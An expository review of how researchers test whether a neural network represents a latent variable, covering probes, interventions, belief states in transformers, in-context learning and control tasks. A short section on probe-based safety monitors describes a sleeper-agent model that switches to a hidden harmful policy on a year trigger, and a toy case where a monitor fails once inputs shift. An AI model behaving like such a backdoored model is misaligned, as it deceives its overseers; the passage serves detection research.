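# When a hypothesized latent variable is actually represented inside a neural network

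## What it means to say that a network represents a latent variable

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers posit to explain how data came about, but that never appears in the data. For example, the written record of a board game lists moves but not positions, even though the position determines which moves are legal. Similarly, the words in a sentence come without labels such as noun or verb, and a table of a planet's positions omits the force that bends its path. The data-generating process is the mechanism, real or assumed, that produced the data. Mathematically, it is a function $g$ that turns latent variables $c$ into observations, $x = g(c)$.

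A neural network learns from the observations alone. When it predicts them well, researchers often claim that it also represents the latent variable. For example, they may claim that a model trained only on lists of moves represents the current board internally. It is hard to know what evidence would justify such a claim, because the researcher chose the variable and it played no part in training. The model was trained only to predict moves, and the board was neither an input nor a target.

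Some theorists assume that true latent variables exist and work out when a method could recover them from data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that people who study trained networks usually cannot start from that assumption, because they have no true labels for the concepts inside. They risk reading human concepts into a network that doesn't represent them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to topic modelling, where software sorts documents into clusters by their words and people then name the clusters, including the arbitrary ones. A network may also rely on regular, reusable information that humans have no word for, and researchers who search only for their own variable would miss it.

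### Layers, activations, probes and interventions

A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and computes a new vector from it. The vector a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. The input is $a^{(0)} = x$, each later activation is $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, and the last one is the output. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a separate vector for every position in the text, so each activation is identified by its input, layer and position.

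A probe is a separate model trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on inputs for which the variable's value is known, records the activations at one layer, fits the probe to some of these examples and tests it on the rest, all without changing the network. The simplest common kind is the linear probe, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are fitted parameters, and $g$ converts the raw score into a prediction. More flexible probes add hidden layers between $h$ and the prediction. Linear probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which applied them to a classifier and found that the classes were easier to separate with a flat boundary in deeper layers.

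An intervention changes an activation while the network is running, so that the researcher can see what happens afterwards. One kind removes information. If a probe has found a direction $w$ along which the variable varies, the researcher can subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

Another kind of intervention, called patching, replaces part of the activation with the corresponding part from a different input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes removal as a test of what happens without the information and patching as a test of whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. A third kind, steering, adds a vector to the activation to push the output in a chosen direction.

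### Four claims

"The network represents Z" can mean at least four things, and each calls for different evidence.

**Z is decodable.** Some probe, however complex, can predict Z from the activations. *Probing artificial neural networks* explains why this requirement is weak.

That 2021 paper argues that if each layer computes only from the layer before it, no layer can hold information about the input that earlier layers lacked. So whatever a probe can decode from a late layer, some probe can decode from an earlier layer and from the raw input. Neuroscientists call the resulting problem "decoding from the retina". The signals leaving the eye determine which object is in view, but the retina does not recognise objects.

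Some researchers defend this weak sense. *Readout Representation* (2025) formalises an informational view, on which an internal state represents a signal because it carries information about that signal. In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) report that machine learning researchers commonly talk this way. They note that this usage is so broad that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Joshi and colleagues use a stricter standard. If a probe can predict from some layer whether a language model will refuse a request, they accept that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model represents refusal there.

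**Z is accessible.** A probe from a stated simple class, usually the linear one, can predict Z from the network's activations. Researchers usually choose linear probes because the next layer's units also begin by taking weighted sums, so a linear probe roughly imitates what the network could extract in one step. Accessibility always depends on who or what is reading the activations. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which only someone with the key can read. A probe's score also depends on how much the probe can memorise, which researchers check using control tasks with random labels.

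**Z is used.** Changing the information about Z in the activations changes the network's later computation or its output in the way that Z predicts. Neither decodability nor accessibility guarantees this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. The change has to match what Z predicts because damage to almost any active part of a network will change the output somehow. The paper therefore separates causal relevance (changing a component affects behaviour) from causal role (the component does the particular job that the researcher ascribes to it).

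Definitions of use differ in what the experimenter changes. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, an audit of a benchmark for recognising what drones intend to do, Su and Zhang (2026) say that a classifier uses a variable if setting that variable to different values changes the distribution of its predictions. Their test changes the variable itself, for instance in a simulator, and a network could pass it without any single internal state that holds the variable. The definition here concerns changes to the activations, because the claim is about the network's internals.

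**Some internal state is about Z.** The state can therefore misrepresent Z. Philosophers call the state the vehicle and what it represents the content, and they disagree over what gives a vehicle its content.

### Three small networks

A toy example shows how these claims differ. Each input has two bits, $a$ and $b$, and all four combinations are equally common. Let Z be their exclusive or, $a$ XOR $b$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Network 1 copies both bits into its hidden layer and outputs $a$. Network 2 does the same but also computes Z in an extra hidden unit, which has no outgoing connections. Network 3 has the same hidden layer as network 2 but outputs the value of the Z unit.

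| | Hidden layer | Output | Flexible probe for Z | Best linear probe for Z | Output after deleting Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | $a$, $b$ | $a$ | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | unchanged |
| Network 2 | $a$, $b$, Z | $a$ | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | unchanged |
| Network 3 | $a$, $b$, Z | Z | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | always 0 |

The flexible probe succeeds on every hidden layer because each one contains both $a$ and $b$, which determine Z. On network 1 the probe computes the XOR itself, for example as $a + b - 2ab$.

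A linear probe cannot do that. Suppose it answers 1 when $ua + vb + k > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Getting the two matching inputs right requires $k \le 0$ and $u + v + k \le 0$, which add up to $u + v + 2k \le 0$. Getting the two differing inputs right requires $u + k > 0$ and $v + k > 0$, which add up to $u + v + 2k > 0$. No choice of $u$, $v$ and $k$ satisfies both. A linear probe can easily get three of the four inputs right, since the rule "answer 1 if $a + b > \tfrac{1}{2}$" fails only when both bits are 1. On networks 2 and 3, the linear probe copies the Z unit.

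Deleting Z changes the output only in network 3. Network 1 has no Z unit, but overwriting $b$ with 0 removes the information about Z, because only $a$ remains and the original Z was 1 half the time for either value of $a$. The output is still $a$. In network 2, the experimenter can set the Z unit to 0, and also overwrite $b$ to remove every trace of Z, without changing the output. In network 3, setting the Z unit to 0 makes the output 0 on all inputs, which is wrong for two of them. Setting it to 1 on the input (0, 0) makes the output 1, as if the bits had differed, which is the specific change required for the network to count as using Z.

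Network 3 also shows that a variable can be decodable even when the network isn't using it. Zeroing the Z unit ruins the output, but the hidden layer still contains $a$ and $b$, so a flexible probe trained on the altered activations still scores 4 of 4.

Z is decodable in all three networks, accessible in networks 2 and 3, and used in network 3. Whether the unit in network 3 is about Z is a separate question. Suppose a fault switches the unit to 1 when both bits are 1. We could say that the unit now wrongly indicates that the bits differ, or that it never indicated whether they differ and is simply a number that sets the output. The probe scores and deletion results are the same under both descriptions.

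In larger networks, Z can become accessible without any unit for it. Suppose a hidden layer holds $a$, $b$ and a third unit that is 1 only when both bits are 1. Then Z equals $a + b$ minus twice the third unit, so a linear probe gets all four cases right although no unit in the layer stands for Z alone. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a similar explanation for why linear probes can so often read XORs of input features out of trained models. In its toy model, the XOR was linearly readable, but only with much larger probe weights than a plain input feature needed, so the usual penalties on large weights would favour the plain feature. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) notes that a probe can recover parts of any variable even from an untrained layer with random weights.

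*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) examines a trained counterpart of network 3, in the form of two small transformers that had learned a rule whose answer is the XOR of three neighbouring bits. A linear probe for the XOR was at chance after the first layer and 98.4% accurate after the second, and zeroing the second layer destroyed performance completely. Together, these results are much stronger evidence than either one alone. But zeroing a whole layer is less precise than switching off one unit, because it removes everything the layer does, so the paper claims that the models compute XOR but not that it has found the only circuit that does so.

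A researcher who knows that a network computes XOR still has to choose which intermediate variables to look for, because several combinations of logic gates compute XOR. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two candidate algorithms on a small XOR network and found 159 minimal ways to match their steps perfectly to the network's activations, including at least one for each algorithm. So even when one set of variables fits the activations well, a different set may fit equally well.

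### Why the difference matters in practice

Developers have begun to use probes as safety monitors. The paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from a diagnostic tool to monitors that flag high-stakes conversations or hidden deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read the text. A probe takes little extra compute because it reuses activations that the network has already computed.

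Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and switches to a hidden harmful policy when the year is 2024. Researchers took pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other. None of the pairs contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Yet the resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input scored higher than a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100.

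Barez and colleagues argue that decodability is enough for a filter, which has to detect danger but not explain it. Yet their survey also lists evaluating a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probing. The two positions are compatible if the filter's job is narrow, because it works as long as the variable it reads stays correlated with the behaviour it guards against. Using a monitor more broadly requires the further assumption that the network's behaviour depends on that variable.

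That assumption fails in Network 2. Suppose a monitor reads the Z unit to predict the output, and its developers test it only on inputs where $b$ is 0. Z equals $a$ on those inputs, so the monitor is always right. When $b$ is 1, Z is the opposite of $a$, and the monitor is always wrong, even though it still reads Z without error.

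## Whether good prediction requires tracking the latent variable

The toy networks with a Z unit had one because someone put it there. When a network learns from data alone, we need some reason to expect Z inside it at all. The usual reason is an argument from good prediction. For a network that predicts the next token in a sequence (the next word, move or symbol), it runs as follows:

1. The data depend on Z.
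2. The best prediction of what comes next depends on what the past reveals about Z.
3. The network predicts nearly as well as possible.
4. So the network's internal state carries what the past reveals about Z.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes an informal claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. The paper then makes this idea precise enough to test.

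### Belief states

Their test uses hidden Markov models (HMMs), which are simple enough that the argument can be checked exactly. An HMM is always in one of a few hidden states, and its current state is the latent variable. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each token $x$ has a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$.

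An observer who knows all the matrices still usually can't tell which state the process is in, and *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) points out that a transformer can't either. The most any predictor can have is the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. So the argument's conclusion is about the probabilities for Z, not its actual value. The two coincide when the tokens so far determine Z, as the moves in a board game determine the position.

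If the current belief state is the row vector $\eta$ and the next token is $x$, the new belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator weighs each state by how well it explains the token and moves the process one step on. The denominator, which is the probability of the token, rescales the result so that it sums to 1.

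Shai and colleagues illustrate this with the Zero-One-Random process, which cycles through the states $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$ in that order. $S_0$ always emits 0, $S_1$ always emits 1, and $S_R$ emits either bit with equal probability. Suppose an observer starts with probability 1/3 on each state and then sees a 1. $S_0$ could not have emitted it. $S_1$ would certainly have emitted it and then moved to $S_R$, so $S_R$ gets a weight of 1/3. $S_R$ would have emitted it half the time and then moved to $S_0$, so $S_0$ gets a weight of 1/6. Dividing these weights by their sum, 1/2, gives the belief state (1/3, 0, 2/3) over ($S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$). If the observer then sees a 0, the belief state becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0).

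| Tokens seen | Belief over $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the next two are 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

After 1 and then 0, the next token has a 1/2 chance of being 0, the same as before any evidence. But the two belief states are different, and they lead to different predictions for the token after that.

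### What the argument guarantees

The argument is strongest for a recurrent network, which updates a single vector with each token and keeps no other record of the past. Suppose two pasts lead to the same vector. The network will then make the same predictions after both, as long as the same tokens follow. If those predictions are always optimal, the two pasts must give every possible future the same probability. An optimal network must therefore have different vectors for pasts that give different probabilities to any future. So training on the next token alone can force a network to keep information needed to predict later tokens. A network that stored only the prediction "1/2" after 1 and then 0 would lack the information it needs to predict the token after next.

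A transformer can look back at every earlier token at each prediction, so it doesn't have to carry anything forward. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is "much less obvious" for transformers. The input tokens already provide the information that prediction requires, so the argument guarantees little more than that the belief state is decodable.

The proof for recurrent networks shows that certain vectors must differ, but a linear probe may still be unable to tell them apart. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts one of their test processes perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training makes belief states accessible to a linear probe.

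### Belief states in trained transformers

Their main experiment used Mess3, an HMM with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state, and the belief states of Mess3 form a fractal inside it. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its residual stream, the 64-dimensional vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Using linear regression from these vectors to the true belief states, they found a two-dimensional plane on which the activations reproduced the fractal.

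A regression with 64 predictors has a lot of freedom, so the study included several controls. The fractal emerged gradually over training, so it did not come from the architecture alone. A regression fitted to 20% of the network's inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs keeps the fractal as a target but breaks its link to the tokens, and the regression then mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

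These controls show that the match is real, but Mess3 can't show that the network tracks anything beyond the next token. In this process the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so any network that outputs the right probabilities will have the belief state in its output. A second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. It avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between belief states as represented in the network. Distances between the true belief states explained these much better ($R^2 = 0.95$) than distances between next-token predictions did ($R^2 = 0.31$).

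This is the paper's best evidence that the network keeps distinctions that the next token doesn't require. But the regression worked only on the combined activations of all layers, and failed on each layer alone. The theory permits this, because a distinction can disappear before the output if the next token doesn't depend on it. The result is still harder to interpret, because no single step of the network takes the activations of all layers as input.

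Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the belief states. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same trained Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They fitted one probe by ordinary least squares, which minimises only prediction error, and others by ridge regression, which also penalises large weights. They then shifted the activation along each probe's directions toward a new belief state, and compared the network's output with the next-token probabilities that this belief state implies.

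The least-squares probe was the better decoder, with a squared error about 40 times lower than that of the best ridge probe. But shifting the activation along its directions had almost no effect. The squared error of the resulting output was 0.214, compared with 0.002 for the ridge probe. The reason is visible in the formula for the weight that a probe puts on one of the activations' principal directions,

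$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where cov is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along it, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the penalty. With no penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance. In this network one such direction, with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, held over 90% of the probe's squared weight. Testing on held-out data did not expose the problem, so the cross-validation in the original study would not have either.

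The network's output depends on the belief state, mostly in the way the theory predicts. But the directions that steer the network give a visibly distorted triangle, so the near-perfect fractal doesn't show what the network uses. Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the output, so their result doesn't show that the network computes each belief state from the previous one. Shai and colleagues had also left that question open.

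### From toy sequences to text

Real text must have far more hidden states than a network's vectors have dimensions, so a language model could only hold a compressed belief state. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes one way to compress it. If the hidden state consists of parts that stay independent given the past, a network can represent a separate belief about each part without losing information. With ten parts that take three values each, a joint belief assigns probabilities to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. The separate beliefs need only $10 \times 2 = 20$ numbers, because each part's three probabilities sum to 1.

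Researchers can't check for belief states in ordinary text without knowing the latent variable behind it. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) therefore added a known one. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a steering vector pushed it in one of eight unrelated directions. The eight directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea knew the ring and the model that wrote the text, and could therefore compute the ideal observer's belief state at every token.

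Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone. A ridge probe on its best layer explained 49% of the variation in the belief state and identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. Jerpelea also trained a transformer on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven at random. Its activations explained 41% of the variation on the original documents. So most of the 49% came from recognising how each direction affects the text, and only the remaining 8 points can reflect the ring. As expected, the gap between the two transformers disappeared before the first switch in each document, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

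The transformer showed a second sign of having learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each of the eight directions and measured how well the averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best in the transformer but ranked near the middle in the two comparison networks. The study made no interventions, so it shows that the belief state is accessible but not that the network uses it.

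Nobody knows the true belief states in an existing language model. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs over three or more states would. The search found 13 candidates. If such a shape encodes a mixture of possibilities, all its coordinates together should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single feature does. Five candidates passed this test, and none of the three comparison groups of random features did.

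Steering separated the candidate groups from the random groups less well, because the random groups scored up to 0.358, higher than most of the candidates. Only one candidate both passed the prediction test and steered better than every random group, with a score of 0.419. It seems to track whether the text is in the first, second or third person. But its predictive advantage held only near the corners of the shape, not in the middle, where a belief state would express uncertainty, so it looks more like a set of categories than a probability distribution.

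The geometry of a language model's belief states may also be curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a fixed distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions were close to the true distribution, and its activations lay on curved surfaces that a linear description might not capture well.

### Different latent variables behind the same data

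In all the experiments with a known answer, the experimenter chose the latent variable, and the data don't determine that choice. For example, an experimenter could split $S_0$ in the Zero-One-Random process into a red copy and a blue copy that behave identically, with a coin toss to decide which one the process enters. The tokens would have exactly the same statistics as before. The color would be part of the data-generating process, but the tokens would carry no information about it, and tracking it would not improve a network's predictions.

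Variables that do matter for prediction are also underdetermined. The probability of a sequence $w$ is $\eta\, T^{(w)} \mathbf{1}$, where $T^{(w)}$ is the product of the matrices for its tokens. For any invertible matrix $S$,

$$\eta\, T^{(w)} \mathbf{1} = (\eta S)\,(S^{-1} T^{(w)} S)\,(S^{-1}\mathbf{1}).$$

The right-hand side describes a process with different states and matrices that gives every sequence the same probability as the original does. (Some of its entries may be negative, in which case it is a generalised HMM.) A linear probe can't distinguish between the two descriptions. If it can read $\eta$ from the activations, multiplying its weights by $S$ lets it read $\eta S$ equally well.

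Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many HMMs can generate the same data. The data do determine the probability of every possible future given each past, and they expect networks to represent the smallest description that yields those probabilities. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested this with a process that no HMM with finitely many states can generate, but that has a compact description as a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory. The networks ran on ordinary computers, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics of the belief state. After training, their activations matched the states of the qubit, and did so more closely than they matched the best finite classical approximation. A researcher who had assumed a finite HMM would have looked for hidden states that played no part in the process.

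The premise that the best prediction depends on what the past reveals about Z also needs qualifying, because a perfect predictor can treat two pasts alike whenever they give all futures the same probabilities, even if Z differs between them. So the argument shows at most that a network keeps the part of Z that affects the future. The network might also account for that part without computing it directly, for example by predicting a planet's next position from recent positions without computing the force.

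### Networks that fall short of the best prediction

The argument also assumes that the network predicts nearly as well as possible. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* by training transformers of four sizes on sequences from a family of about 12,000 related HMMs. To predict well, a network has to infer which HMM generated the sequence. The transformers matched the ideal predictor on the first tokens, fell behind over the next few, when many HMMs still fitted the evidence, and then slowly caught up. Larger models did better on long sequences, but the early gap remained at every size. The assumption is therefore least safe when the evidence is ambiguous, which is when a belief state differs most from a single best guess.

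A network can also predict well by using a shortcut. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 existing language models sequences from 75 HMM configurations, without further training. The predictions generally approached the optimum as the sequences grew longer. In one model, Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe could read the belief state almost perfectly from the second layer onwards. In later layers, patching in the relevant part of another sequence's activation moved the prediction towards the one implied by that sequence's belief state. These results would usually count as good evidence that the model tracks the hidden state.

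Yet Dai and colleagues conclude that the models do not carry out the step-by-step update. The description that best predicted the effects of their interventions was a weighted fit to the last few tokens, even for HMMs where a longer memory would have given better predictions. They found the same thing in a tiny transformer they trained on a single HMM. The transformer's output weights almost equalled those of the best linear predictor from the last eight tokens.

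These findings are compatible because the last few tokens often nearly determine the belief state, so a good summary of those tokens also contains most of the information in the belief state. An intervention on the belief state can therefore succeed even in a network that computes something simpler. The intervention can also fail where a probe succeeds. In OLMo-2-1B, which did poorly on the task, a probe could easily decode the belief state, but replacing the entire activation at a layer did not change the prediction as it should have.

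### In-context learning as inference about a hidden task

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat the task as a latent variable. In their model of the training data, each document has a hidden concept $\theta$, which sets the transition probabilities of an HMM that generates the text. The best prediction then averages over concepts:

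$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta.$$

After $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept $\theta$ relative to the right one $\theta^*$ is proportional to $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$, where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. If $r_n(\theta)$ tends to a negative number, this relative weight shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and the right concept dominates. However, a prompt looks unlike the training text because it strings together unrelated examples. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept still dominates if the evidence for it from each example exceeds the error introduced by this mismatch.

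The proof assumes that the language model has fitted its training distribution exactly, so it is a theorem about that distribution and holds for any perfect predictor, whatever goes on inside it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that the proof doesn't cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. Xie and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on synthetic data of this kind, and both learned in context. However, larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss, which a theory about the training distribution alone can't explain.

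Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a consequence of the Bayesian account that they could test from outputs alone. Suppose that the order of the observations doesn't matter, as with repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian's prediction for the next toss must then equal the prediction for any later toss:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n}).$$

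This is the martingale property, and it implies that a model can't learn anything, on average, from data it generated itself. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior has seen 30 heads in 50 tosses and gives the next head a probability of 31/52. If they simulate a toss using that probability and update on it, their new prediction is 32/53 after a head and 31/53 after a tail. The average is $\frac{31}{52}\cdot\frac{32}{53} + \frac{21}{52}\cdot\frac{31}{53} = \frac{31}{52}$, as before.

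Falck and colleagues had language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4, continue such sequences and compared the results with a Bayesian reference. On coin tosses, most models stayed within the expected range for short continuations but often left it for long ones. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a text version with patients and symptoms. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

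That conclusion holds for a Bayesian who is sure that order doesn't matter. But order does matter in most training text, and an ideal observer of such text would assign some probability to the sequence changing character, which also breaks the martingale property. The test also uses only outputs, so it can't show that the activations carry no information about $\theta$. It does undermine the inference from "the model learns in context" to "the model predicts as an ideal observer of this task would". The models tested are old now, but newer work supports the same conclusion. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, find that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the martingale test and describes how drifting predictions can stabilise, after which a model behaves coherently.

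### Forcing a network to infer the latent variable

If good prediction required the latent variable, a network made to infer it should predict at least as well as one left to find its own method, and should do better on unfamiliar inputs, where shortcuts fail. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) compared two such designs. In a standard transformer, the prediction for a new input could draw directly on all the examples. In the other design, one network had to compress the examples into a short vector, and a second network made the prediction using only that vector and the new input. In linear regression, for instance, where the examples come from $y = z^\top x$, the vector should contain the weights $z$.

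On familiar inputs, the standard transformer did about as well as the modified one, or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, such as regression questions drawn from a range three times as wide, the modified design had no general advantage. On most tasks, a linear probe could read the true latent variable $z$ from the compressed vector, and explicitly training the network to put $z$ there barely helped. When Mittal and colleagues replaced the second network with the true formula, performance on unfamiliar inputs improved greatly on most tasks, so the original network had inferred $z$ but had not learned to predict from it correctly.

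They also searched both designs for activations they could change to produce the answer a different $z$ would give. They found such activations in the compressed vector but not in the standard transformer. The failed search doesn't prove that the standard transformer has no state for $z$. But the standard transformer predicted just as well, so its accuracy was no evidence that it had one.

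## Probes, control tasks and selectivity

Since good predictions don't show that a network has a state for Z, researchers look for one directly, usually with a probe. Training uses $n$ examples, each with an activation $h_i$ and a label $z_i$, and adjusts the probe's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average cross-entropy

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q_\theta(z_i \mid h_i),$$

where $q_\theta(z_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A probe that is always certain and always right has a loss of 0 bits, and one that gives two labels equal odds has a loss of 1 bit.

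Because a probe learns from labels, it may learn to do the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. So if a probe predicts parts of speech accurately, the network may have already computed them, or the probe may have computed them from information about the words. Testing on new sentences doesn't distinguish these two cases, because a probe that has learned to tag words by itself will do well on those too.

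### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo gives each word a vector that ignores context, then passes these vectors through two recurrent layers that process the sentence in both directions. Their probes predicted a word's part-of-speech tag from its activation in the first of these layers. The 45 possible tags came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text tagged by hand.

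The control task measures how much a probe can learn without any help from grammar. It uses the same words and 45 tags, but assigns each distinct word one tag at random, drawing common tags more often, and keeps that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might be tagged as an adverb throughout, and "quickly" as a number. Grammatical information is useless here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

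Because each word keeps its tag, a probe that memorises perfectly gets every word it saw in training right and has to guess only the rest. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new tag for every occurrence, all probes would have scored at chance on new sentences, and the task would not have measured how much they can memorise.

They then define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

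| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, a linear probe and a probe with 1,000 hidden units were almost equally accurate. But the larger probe also learned the arbitrary tags with 92.8% accuracy. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encoded the grammar, since a probe with this much capacity could score well by memorising words. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, since its 71.2% accuracy on the arbitrary tags is far above chance for 45 tags.

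Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most common way to constrain probes, but it didn't improve selectivity. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the larger probe had a selectivity of 4.1. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point, so most of the units were unnecessary for that task.

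The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In "Environmental Systems Co.", the annotators tagged "Systems" as a singular proper noun, but the flexible probe often tagged such words as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two cues, that the word is part of a name and that it looks plural. If so, the distinction may come from the probe rather than from ELMo. But the flexible probe was better at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases like "rental equipment".

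Selectivity is a less useful guide on harder tasks. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. For the control task, they chose at random whether each word would always attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, but it scored 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. Even after they tuned every probe for selectivity, the most accurate one had two hidden layers. They concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher may reasonably choose a more flexible probe to find it.

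### What control accuracy measures

Control tasks complicate the common practice of comparing layers by probe accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0) because its control accuracy there was only 65.2%. They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the original word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word. Since a word's identity strongly predicts its part of speech, the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

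Selectivity doesn't answer that question either. If a copy of each word's identity were appended to ELMo's second layer, the grammatical information already there would be unchanged, but the control task would become easier and selectivity would fall. Barez and colleagues read high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. That reading is reasonable when comparing probes on one layer, but not when comparing layers that differ in how easily a probe can recover the word's identity.

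Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into this problem when they tried to replace the probe with the network itself. They trained only a prefix of 200 vectors, which they put in front of the input to GPT-2, and read the part-of-speech tag from the model's next-token probabilities. They ran the same tests on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and compared the results with those of ordinary probes.

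| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

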